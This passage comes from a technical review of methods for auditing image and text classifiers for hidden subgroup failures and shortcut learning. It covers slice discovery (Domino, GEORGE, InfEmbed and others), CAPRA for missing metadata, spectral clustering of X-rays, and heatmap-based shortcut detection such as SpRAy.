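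If every attribute splits the data in half independently of the others, a slice with k conditions holds about 10,000 / 2^k cases, or 156 for six conditions and 78 for seven. An auditor who wants at least 100 cases per slice can use at most six conditions, which leaves about 3 million of the 3.5 billion combinations. With a Bonferroni correction for 3 million tests, a gap would have to exceed five standard errors to be statistically significant. Pruning like SliceLine's can speed up the search but doesn't increase the number of cases in each slice.

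*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) estimates that fairness audits in Europe may have to cover several thousand subgroups, with data that are expensive to collect because someone has to establish the right answer for each case. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for subgroup audits, limits the number of subgroups by letting the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits are sensible, but they leave out smaller and more specific groups, so the audit can miss failures confined to those groups.

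Someone also has to think of each attribute and label it. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, make this their main argument for automatic discovery. A vision model might fail on a particular pose, background or kind of lighting, and it is very hard to anticipate them all. Their method searches a network's embedding for regions of high loss. In a model that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative, it turned up reviews written in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English and consistently called them negative. A "language" column would have exposed this, but few people would think to add one to a dataset that looks English. d'Eon and colleagues still recommend scoring models on known sensitive groups, and present their method as an addition to such audits.

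In practice, many lists of subgroups are short. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group. The paper's own experiment used one of the best-annotated collections available, with more than 80 recorded factors for over 200,000 chest X-rays. A network that detects an enlarged heart had an overall accuracy of 0.87. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 recorded subgroups, but from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups found by clustering.

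That comparison makes the clustering look better than it is. The algorithm had access to the network's predictions, and the three worst groups all have a high rate of positive predictions. In the worst group, the network classified almost every film as positive and about 61% of them were, so the accuracy of 0.61 is mostly the share of positive predictions that were right. Accuracy on the other twelve groups ran from 0.83 to 0.92, a narrower range than on the recorded subgroups. Two groups of side-view films are a better sign of a hidden factor, because they had similar recorded attributes but accuracies of 0.91 and 0.85. The team could not say what distinguished the two groups.

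### CAPRA and missing metadata

Sometimes the auditor knows which attributes matter but has no values for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, point out that hospitals often deploy imaging models where patient demographics, camera type and image quality are missing or inconsistently recorded. A good average can then hide failures on groups that matter clinically. Their method, CAPRA (Calibrated Proxy-Axis Risk Auditing), estimates the missing values from the images:

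1. For each attribute, such as age group or image quality, a separate model predicts the value from the image.
2. A small set of images with true metadata shows how far to trust these predictions. CAPRA softens overconfident probabilities and mixes in the observed error rates. If a fifth of the images predicted to be "good" are really "fair", part of the probability moves to "fair".
3. CAPRA estimates the diagnostic model's error for each value of each attribute, leaving out values with too few cases.
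4. It gives each attribute a weight proportional to the reliability of its predictions multiplied by the size of the gap it reveals. Developers can use these weights to retrain the diagnostic model with more emphasis on the cases it handles badly.

CAPRA scores each attribute separately and does not try to cross them all, because the number of cases per combination shrinks too quickly.

Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, skin lesion photographs and chest X-rays. The largest gaps they found were 18.2 points between age groups for the retina and 50.3 points between parts of the body for skin lesions. They also added CAPRA to five existing training methods meant to protect weak groups. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate, rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the method that did best on the retina, it rose from 66.9% to 79.0%. The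 exception was a method that retrains only a network's last layer, which was the best method on chest X-rays without CAPRA. Adding CAPRA lowered its worst-group accuracy there from 77.7% to 74.5%, and its balanced accuracy, the average over the diagnostic classes, from 89.5% to 81.0%.

An auditor cares more about whether the estimated groups match the real ones. CAPRA's groups agreed with the attribute behind the largest gap in 83.3% of retina cases and 81.7% of skin cases, compared with 37.4% and 27.8% for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the model's decisions. On chest X-rays ExMap did better, with 84.2% against 70.5%. CAPRA had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to predict those attributes and ExMap was not. CAPRA needs only modest labelling, though. On the retina images, most of the improvement came with 5% of the calibration budget.

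CAPRA can therefore fill in values for an attribute that somebody has named, provided the attribute leaves some trace in the image. Like the programs that search recorded attributes, it doesn't propose new ones.

### Shortcuts that leave no errors

The failures described so far all produce errors in the test set, even if nobody has sorted those errors into the right groups. A shortcut may produce no errors there, as in the imagined test set where every pneumothorax came with a drain. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when position no longer went with shape.

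At least three rules separate the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on a test set drawn from the same source as the training set, so accuracy on that set can't be used to tell which rule a model learned.

Slicing the pictures by position can still miss the shortcut, even when position is recorded. The top-right slice contains only stars, and the network labels them all correctly. Moons at the top right would expose the shortcut, but there are none in the data. An auditor who tabulates position against label would notice the empty cell, and should treat it as a warning, though not as proof that the network uses position.

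Methods that start from a model's errors fail here too, since there are no errors to group. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports this problem on a benchmark of dog images in four classes. During training, each class appeared in two kinds of location. The network made at most five errors per class on held-out images from the same locations, but its worst-group accuracy was 34.1% on a test set with other locations. Alavi's method proposes shortcuts by contrasting the images a model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it is most confident about. In its first run on this benchmark, it kept four explanations, and none matched the list of location words fixed beforehand. Two described backgrounds in other words, and two were about whether the dog was running or standing. Later runs found matching explanations, so near-errors may still contain some information.

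The cue does not have to match the label perfectly. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network's test accuracy was 99.2%, but its accuracy on its worst group was 0.0%. If the cues vary independently, all four are wrong in only about one picture in 160,000, so an ordinary test set would almost certainly contain no such picture. Slicing by a single cue would not reveal the problem either. The patch is wrong in 5% of the data, and even if that slice contained all the network's errors, accuracy on it would still be 84%.

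d'Eon and colleagues raise a further worry about their own method. A network that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background may represent little except the background. A search of its embedding might then be unable to separate the two kinds of bird in the same setting, which it would have to do to isolate the errors. They had not tested this, but they warn that their method can show that a systematic error exists and cannot prove that a model has none.

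Alavi notes that two different causal explanations can account for exactly the same training data but imply that different features will remain predictive elsewhere. When that happens, no method can identify the shortcut from those data alone. The auditor also needs other information, such as images from another hospital, edited versions of the same images, or knowledge of how the disease and its treatment are related.

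## How to find error slices by clustering

When a model's failures do leave errors in the test set, slice discovery can look for them by grouping similar examples, in the hope that errors with a common cause will land in the same group. Most of the methods that researchers published between 2019 and 2023 follow one recipe:

1. Take labelled examples that the developers held out of training, because a model usually makes too few errors on its training data.
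2. Turn each example into an embedding.
3. If needed, compress the embeddings into fewer numbers, which makes clustering easier.
4. Group the examples, usually with some weight on the model's errors.
5. Rank the groups, show the worst ones to a person, and ask what their members share.

The 2019 k-means search on chest X-rays was an early version that used error rates only to choose among finished clusters.

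### Domino step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that later papers regularly use as a baseline. It needs only a model's predictions, so an auditor can run it on a commercial system without access to the model's internals.

Domino takes its embeddings from a separate network. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. CLIP is poorly suited to X-rays, so Domino's developers trained similar networks on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino then compresses each embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

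Next, Domino fits a mixture model with 25 groups. Each group j has a size, a centre and spread in the embedding space, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. The fit maximises

sum over examples i of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

where z is the embedding, y the true label, ŷ the model's prediction and γ the weight on labels and predictions. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It calculates how likely each example is to belong to each group, then re-estimates each group from its likely members. Every group starts out with almost only one kind of outcome, such as false negatives, because groups that started out mixed tended to stay mixed.

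For example, suppose the network misses a pneumothorax on a film that could belong to either of two equally large groups of pneumothorax films. The film's embedding is 1,000 times as likely in group A as in group B. The network misses 10% of the films in A and 80% of those in B, so a miss is 8 times as likely in B. With γ = 1, that factor of 8 is too small to outweigh the embedding, and the film goes to A. With γ = 10, the value in the published experiments, the factor becomes 8^10, or about a billion, and the film goes to B. The weight γ has to be large partly because the embedding term multiplies 128 densities together, while the label and the prediction contribute one factor each.

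Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model does not perform poorly on them. A high γ can also make a problem look worse than it is. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that collects only the other 10% would make the model's accuracy on such pictures appear to be 0%.

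The mixture also describes groups on which the model does well, so Domino has to rank the groups. For each group, it adds up the absolute differences between each class's share of the labels and its share of the predictions. If 90% of the films in a group show a pneumothorax and the network predicts one for 20%, the score is |0.2 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4. A group with 50 missed cases and 50 false alarms would score 0, since its labels and predictions would both split evenly. The starting groups and the high γ should both make such groups rare.

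Finally, Domino describes the group in words. It averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves what distinguishes the group from that class. It then returns the closest match from a list of candidate phrases. For one photograph collection, the list combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, it consisted of radiologists' reports. In tests on photographs with known error slices, the top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The name was among the top ten in 49% to 57%. If no phrase on the list describes the group's distinguishing characteristic, the description will be wrong.

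The team also tried a much simpler method, which only sorts examples into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. On photographs, it did better than Domino's mixture model at finding slices caused by a spurious correlation. This makes sense because if a network relies heavily on drains, most of the pneumothoraces it misses will have no drain, so the list of missed cases is already close to the slice. Reading through the false negatives and false positives is therefore a good first step for an auditor before trying anything more complicated.

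### Other choices at each step

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters examples and then retrains the model to do better on its worst cluster. D'Eon and colleagues found the Spanish reviews with a method called Spotlight, and Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) added InfEmbed.

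| Method | Embedding | Compression | Grouping | How errors enter | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Model's own last hidden layer | Usually to one or two numbers | Clusters within each class | Optionally, through the part of the embedding that decides the prediction | Accuracy |
| Spotlight | Model's own last hidden layer | None | One region at a time | The search maximises loss | Order of discovery |
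| Domino | CLIP or similar | To 128 numbers | Mixture over all classes | Weight γ on label and prediction | Gap between labels and predictions |
| PlaneSpot | Model's own last hidden layer | To two numbers | Mixture within each class | Model's confidence as a third number | Error rate × number of errors |
| InfEmbed | Influence of the training data | To 100 numbers | k-means over all classes | Built into the embedding | Limits on accuracy and size set by the user |

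A model's last hidden layer holds the numbers from which it computes its output. Clustering on this layer requires no outside network, which helps with kinds of data that have no equivalent of CLIP. But the layer may lack details that the model didn't need for its task. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured Domino's precision, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. On photographs, precision was nearly 15 points lower with the last layer of the model under test than with CLIP. The difference was much smaller for slices caused by a spurious correlation, since a model that relies on a cue has to represent it.

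Sohoni and colleagues got mixed results from the same comparison. One of their networks classified celebrity photographs as blond or not blond, and did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond class. When GEORGE clustered the network's own embeddings, blond men made up 14% of the cluster that best matched them. With embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image network, they made up 93%. On the other three datasets, however, retraining worked better with clusters from the network's own embeddings, so an auditor should try both if possible.

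Compression matters most in PlaneSpot, which uses scvis to reduce each embedding to two numbers. Scvis was first used to identify cell types, a task that also involves finding small groups in data with many measurements. PlaneSpot then adds the model's confidence in the right class as a third number. Eyuboglu and colleagues had similarly added the loss to a full-length embedding, but often failed to find the weak slices, probably because the loss had little influence among so many other numbers. PlaneSpot combines the confidence with only two. To balance severity and size, it ranks groups by error rate times number of errors. A group of 20 examples with 15 errors scores 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, slightly more than a group of 1,000 with 100 errors, which scores 0.1 × 100 = 10.

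Ordinary clustering tended to absorb small groups into larger neighbours, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out those that look spurious. This helped with a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network's overall AUC was 0.957, but 48% of the benign pictures contained a coloured patch that made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the pictures with patches from those without. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster of benign lesions without patches, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The AUC was 0.922 when the only benign pictures included were those without patches, and 0.875 when the only ones included were of lesions that had needed a biopsy.

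The clusters are less reliable for measuring how bad a failure is. A bird classifier with an overall accuracy of 97.3% scored 63.3% on its worst true group and 76.8% on its worst cluster. The cluster revealed a serious problem but understated it, because it also contained birds from other groups.

Spotlight does not divide up the data at all. It searches for a single region where the average loss is as high as possible, giving each example the weight

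weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

The search adjusts the centre and τ, which controls the width of the region. The weights must add up to at least a minimum, or the search would settle on a few extreme errors. d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that smaller regions showed no pattern and larger ones were too broad. To find the next region, the program reduces the losses in the region it just found and searches again.

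Spotlight's regions can include several classes, unlike GEORGE's clusters. On a network that predicts gender from photographs, the first five regions consisted mainly of faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The images in each of GEORGE's clusters for the same network had little in common beyond their label. Spotlight was less convincing on chest X-rays. It picked out films with a letter "R" at the side and films with very high contrast, but both were also easy to spot in a plain list of the largest errors. One drawback is that a region can mix false positives and false negatives, because loss does not distinguish between them.

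### Errors with the same source in the training data

InfEmbed uses a different measure of similarity, which Wang and colleagues designed to group errors that have the same cause in the training data. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the test example's loss would change if the developer removed the training example and retrained the model. Two test examples are similar if the same training examples help and harm them. A full list of influences for each test example would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses it to 100 numbers and then applies k-means.

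If only the model's last layer counts, the similarity of two examples has a simple form:

similarity = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here x is the last-layer embedding, y is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The dot multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results.

Suppose a network gives two pneumothorax films only a 10% chance of pneumothorax. For each film, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9), so the first bracket is 1.62. If the network had instead classified one of them correctly at 95%, the bracket would be 0.09. If one were instead a healthy film that the network called positive at 90%, the bracket would be −1.62. So when the embeddings are similar, clustering groups errors of the same kind and separates opposite errors, while confident correct predictions have little effect. InfEmbed does this without a weight to tune, whereas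 Domino needs γ.

InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most harm the model's predictions on a group, which helps the auditor look for the cause of the errors. In a test on everyday photographs, one group combined two seemingly unrelated classes, vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training pictures all showed a clock hand, which the model apparently confused with a thin snake. In a test on news articles, the model had an accuracy of 3% on a group of 139 articles. Most were labelled "science and technology", but the model predicted "business". Many of the articles were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong rather than the predictions.

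A test with a planted shortcut is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups, and left the test X-rays unchanged. The worst group that InfEmbed found came from the affected age group each time, and about 80% of the most harmful training X-rays carried the planted mark. But every training X-ray from that age group carried it, so the 80% figure could reflect the age group rather than the mark. An auditor would still have good reason to look closely at those X-rays, because training examples usually help the model with test cases from their own class.

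In Wang and colleagues' tests, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. InfEmbed requires access to the training data and the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

### The assumption that failures lie close together

All these methods can find a failing group only if its members lie close together in the chosen embedding. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that this closeness emerges in trained networks, and that nobody yet knows how much it depends on the architecture or the training method.

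Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network is more accurate on one subclass of a class than on another, the two must be separated to some degree in its last hidden layer. The network computes its prediction from that layer, so it would be equally accurate on both subclasses if they had the same distribution there. In the drain study, for example, the network classified 99% of the pneumothoraces with drains and 85% of the others as positive at one threshold, so their distributions in the embedding space differed by at least 14 percentage points.

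This argument guarantees some separation between the films the network catches and those it misses, but the auditor can already tell these apart using the labels. To identify a cause, the auditor needs missed films without drains to lie apart from films missed because they were blurred, which the argument does not guarantee.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) raise a related objection in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. Training pushes a network to ignore variations irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as sharpness or detector noise. When one of these variations causes failures, the embedding may no longer encode it, in which case clustering the embeddings cannot reveal it.

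A variation that left no trace in the last layer could not change the prediction, so the objection is too strong as stated. A weaker version is plausible, in which the variation survives only as a small shift towards the wrong answer and the affected films lie among errors with other causes. Embeddings from an outside network may keep more of the variation, but its developers probably also trained it to recognise content and ignore noise.

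### Clustering by frequency spectrum

Halimi and colleagues therefore group the films without using the network. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves, from coarse to fine. For each film, they average the strength of the waves over all directions at each level of fineness, which gives a curve. Blur lowers the fine end of the curve, and noise tends to raise it. They then group films whose curves have a similar shape, ignoring overall strength.

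They trained networks to detect three conditions on chest X-rays from Stanford: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then pooled test X-rays from Stanford and three other collections, divided them into between 2 and 10 clusters, and measured how much the AUC varied from cluster to cluster. Some variation is inevitable because small groups give noisy AUCs, so they also measured it for a completely random division and for a random division that kept each cluster's size and share of positive X-rays. Averaged over 50 runs, the AUC varied more across the spectral clusters than across either random division, sometimes nearly twice as much. Two other network designs gave similar results.

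The random groups rule out cluster size and the share of positive films as explanations, but not the source of the films. The networks' AUCs differed between collections, and each collection may have its own typical spectrum, so the clustering might have partly sorted the films by hospital.

Another experiment avoided this problem by examining each collection separately. The program merged similar films into clusters until the remaining clusters were too far apart to merge, then pooled all clusters with fewer than ten films into one outlier group.

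| Condition | Collection | AUC on all test films | AUC on outlier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | PadChest | 0.848 | 0.776 |
| Consolidation | MIMIC | 0.765 | 0.575 |
| Consolidation | NIH | 0.793 | 0.772 |
| Atelectasis | PadChest | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| Atelectasis | MIMIC | 0.739 | 0.530 |
| Atelectasis | NIH | 0.778 | 0.737 |
| Pleural effusion | PadChest | 0.920 | 0.956 |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC | 0.787 | 0.660 |
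| Pleural effusion | NIH | 0.835 | 0.645 |

The AUC was lower on the outlier group in seven of nine cases. For pleural effusion in the NIH collection, slices by age, sex and viewing direction had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so slicing by them would not have revealed a group with an AUC of 0.645. On the Stanford films, which came from the same source as the training data, the outliers did not stand out.

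Halimi and colleagues also compared their spectral outliers with those from two methods for detecting films unlike the training data. Averaged over the nine cases, the AUC fell by 0.086 on the spectral outliers, and by 0.025 and 0.032 on those from the other two methods. They did not compare their method with Domino or any other clustering of embeddings, so the claim that embeddings hide these failures is untested. They also used random divisions only in the pooled experiment, so chance may explain some of the gaps in the table.

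The outlier group collects films that fit nowhere else and need not resemble one another, so it is also not a slice in the usual sense. Halimi and colleagues found no visual or demographic difference that readily explained the results. A hospital can use the method to learn that a network may be unreliable on films with unusual spectra, but it would still have to find out what makes those films unusual.

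### Grouping errors by named concepts

In methods from 2019 to 2023, a person or a text-matching step names the groups at the end, and may find no shared attribute to name. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make naming part of the search. One, LADDER, retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind a model's errors, and treats images lacking those attributes as candidate error slices. *CASPER* (2026) describes LADDER and adapts slices to a new purpose, retesting systems built on language models.

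Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with *concept bottleneck models*. These networks first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then compute the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE looks only at examples the model gets wrong. For each concept, it calculates how much the prediction would change if someone set the concept by hand:

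expected change = (1 − c) × D(prediction with the concept off, original prediction) + c × D(prediction with the concept on, original prediction)

Here c is the probability the network assigns to the concept, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest expected change for each class and clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts. It favours groups whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that would most change an example's membership if set by hand.

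The team tested the method on four datasets with known error slices. The table shows precision over the ten most typical members for models that learned the concepts before the labels. HiBug2 generates tags for the images and searches combinations of those tags.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
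| Celebrity faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage because its concepts included the attributes that defined the known slices. For example, the birds dataset had a concept for the background, and the digits dataset had one for the colour red, which was the planted cue. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels. It shares this dependence with the programs that search recorded attributes.

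It adds a diagnosis of where the error arises. In one group of digit images, the network read a 3 on the right as a 2. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but got the sum wrong. The images in this second group were not red, whereas 90% of the training images showing two 1s were. More pictures of the digit 3 might fix the misreading, while the wrong sum calls for more examples of two 1s in colors other than red.

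In the bird dataset, size and background together pushed the model towards the wrong answer for one group of landbirds. The model wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. Researchers usually attribute errors on this dataset to the background, but the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background doesn't fully explain the errors.

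### From whole images to single objects

Clustering whole images works poorly for object detection, where a model has to locate every car or bicycle in a picture. One image may contain ten objects that the model finds and one that it misses, and the cause often lies in the missed object's surroundings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, present a method for this task, first posted as SliceLens, that replaces clusters with written hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". It has three stages:

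1. A language model lists conditions that are likely to cause errors, based on a description of the task. It adds further conditions drawn from captions of objects in the dataset.
2. A model that handles both images and text decides whether each object meets each condition. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", between 0 and 1.
3. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

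In the last stage, GH-ESD sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This is a weak test, because a window may contain as few as five objects, and among many small windows one is likely to show a steep slope by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which requires a strong and statistically significant link between score and error. This seems the better choice, because it performed about as well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77) and held up under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

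To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors on about 12,000 images and defined 21 error slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours labelling these 21 slices and another 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. GH-ESD's precision over the ten highest-scoring objects was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted clustering method. GH-ESD also produced fewer slices for people to read, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. Its precision may be lower in practice because the team had replaced every model error outside the defined slices with the correct answer.

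Most of the performance came from the language model's prior knowledge of difficult images. Precision was 0.62 with hypotheses based on the task description alone and 0.21 with those based on the dataset alone. GH-ESD can therefore find failures that no auditor has listed, but it works best on those that a language model can predict. Zhang and colleagues note that the set of hypotheses may be incomplete.

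They also checked whether a discovered slice could help repair a model. Ordinary further training on pictures of bicycles raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Training with extra weight on pictures that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6.

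## How to look for shortcuts that cause no errors in the test set

A shortcut that agrees with the label on every test example causes no errors there, so slice discovery, which relies on a model's errors, can't find it. To find such a shortcut, an auditor has to examine what the model uses to reach its answers, including the correct ones.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, so they must have relied on cues in its wording. Researchers often discover such flaws by chance or intuition. Lee and colleagues argue that studying a model's internals could reveal them more systematically, provided the interpretation also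 holds on new data.

A toy translation model illustrates the difficulty. Its training text contains only male doctors and no men in other jobs. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to "doctor" or to "male". An auditor can't tell which from the training text, and would need sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

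A heatmap shows which pixels drove a prediction, but nobody can study thousands of heatmaps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in their study of the horse photographs. It sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect a few from each.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score for a class among the pixels:

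sum over pixels of relevance = score for the class

The calculation runs backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2.

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
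2. Shrink the heatmaps and measure how similar each pair is.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside and few between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the fourth suggests four groups.
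5. Plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and have a person inspect the groups, especially the unexpected ones.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The team already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so SpRAy did not discover this shortcut, but the result confirms that it can separate a shortcut from other strategies.

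The aeroplane pictures provide better evidence. The neural network in the same study, which had ignored the source tag, accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The team had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

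*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy to handwritten digits with a planted colour cue. Half of the zeros were red, and all other digits were white. The heatmaps of the zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the intermediate coordinates that spectral clustering computes, which makes the groups easier to see.

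SpRAy needs no list of attributes and no errors, but it does not identify which groups are shortcuts. For instance, whether a horse classifier may use hurdles depends on its purpose. If a network used a drain in every pneumothorax film, all the heatmaps might form a single group, and the auditor would have to notice the drain. SpRAy's comparison of heatmaps also depends on where the relevance lies in the image, which is probably why the source tag produced two groups. Drains enter the chest at different places and angles, so their heatmaps might fall into many groups.

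### Comparing the heatmaps of three models

Achara, Manickam and colleagues at King's College London published *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* in August 2026. Their method tries to separate shortcut regions from task regions automatically by comparing three models. The first is the model under audit. The other two are trained on data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced across the labels. One of these is a reference model that learned the same task as the audited model, and the other learned to predict the attribute itself.

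For each image, the method divides all three heatmaps into a grid of cells and ranks the cells by average relevance. If the audited model uses the attribute, its heatmap should resemble the attribute model's heatmap in ways that the reference model cannot explain. The method therefore predicts both heatmaps from the reference heatmap with a straight-line fit, keeps what is left over, and calculates

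shortcut alignment = correlation between the leftovers of the audited map and the leftovers of the attribute map

A correlation is an average of one product per cell, so the method can show how much each cell adds to it. The cells with positive products form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute models gives a task map. The method then groups images that have similar shortcut and task maps. Most experiments used non-negative matrix factorisation with eight groups, which lets an image belong partly to several groups.

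An earlier version, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), produced one map for the whole dataset. A single map works poorly if the cue appears in different places in different images.

Achara and colleagues introduced a strong correlation between the task label and another attribute in five datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the correlated attribute was sex. The training set had 4,500 X-rays of women with fluid and 4,500 of men without it, but 500 of women without fluid and 500 of men with it. On a balanced test set, one network design's accuracy differed by 41 points between the best and worst of these four groups, compared with 12 points for the reference model. The shortcut maps highlighted the area around the breast shadow and regions below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted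 the lungs. On tissue slides, where the correlated attribute was the hospital group, both kinds of map were mostly diffuse.

The team also covered an eighth of each image to test the maps. On pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, covering the task regions lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering random regions lowered it by 8.7. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. The task maps therefore mark regions that the network's accuracy depends on.

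The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. If the maps mark the shortcut, covering the marked regions should narrow the accuracy gap between groups, but on the bird pictures the gap widened slightly. On the chest X-rays, covering based on maps averaged over each group narrowed the gap for one network by 5.9 points, about the same as random covering (5.7). Using a separate map for each image narrowed it by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random covering. All these results are harder to interpret because covering part of an image also makes it unlike anything in the training data.

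In another test, the team weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions inside the network. This narrowed the gap for all ten combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, but it does not test the shortcut maps on their own because both kinds of region were changed. A region highlighted in a shortcut map is also not necessarily one that the model uses, because a cell counts towards the alignment when its relevance is higher than expected in both models, but also when it is lower than expected in both.

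The method cannot discover a shortcut nobody suspected. Someone must first suspect that the model relies on sex, then label it and collect balanced data to train the other two models. The method can then show where in the image the suspected shortcut lies, and that the location varies between groups of images. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known attribute and suggest using slice discovery first to propose attributes, but that would not help with a shortcut that causes no errors.

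### What explanations reveal to someone who does not know the cue

SpRAy and the King's College method both assume that heatmaps reveal what a model uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for people who do not know which cue to look for. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. The other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

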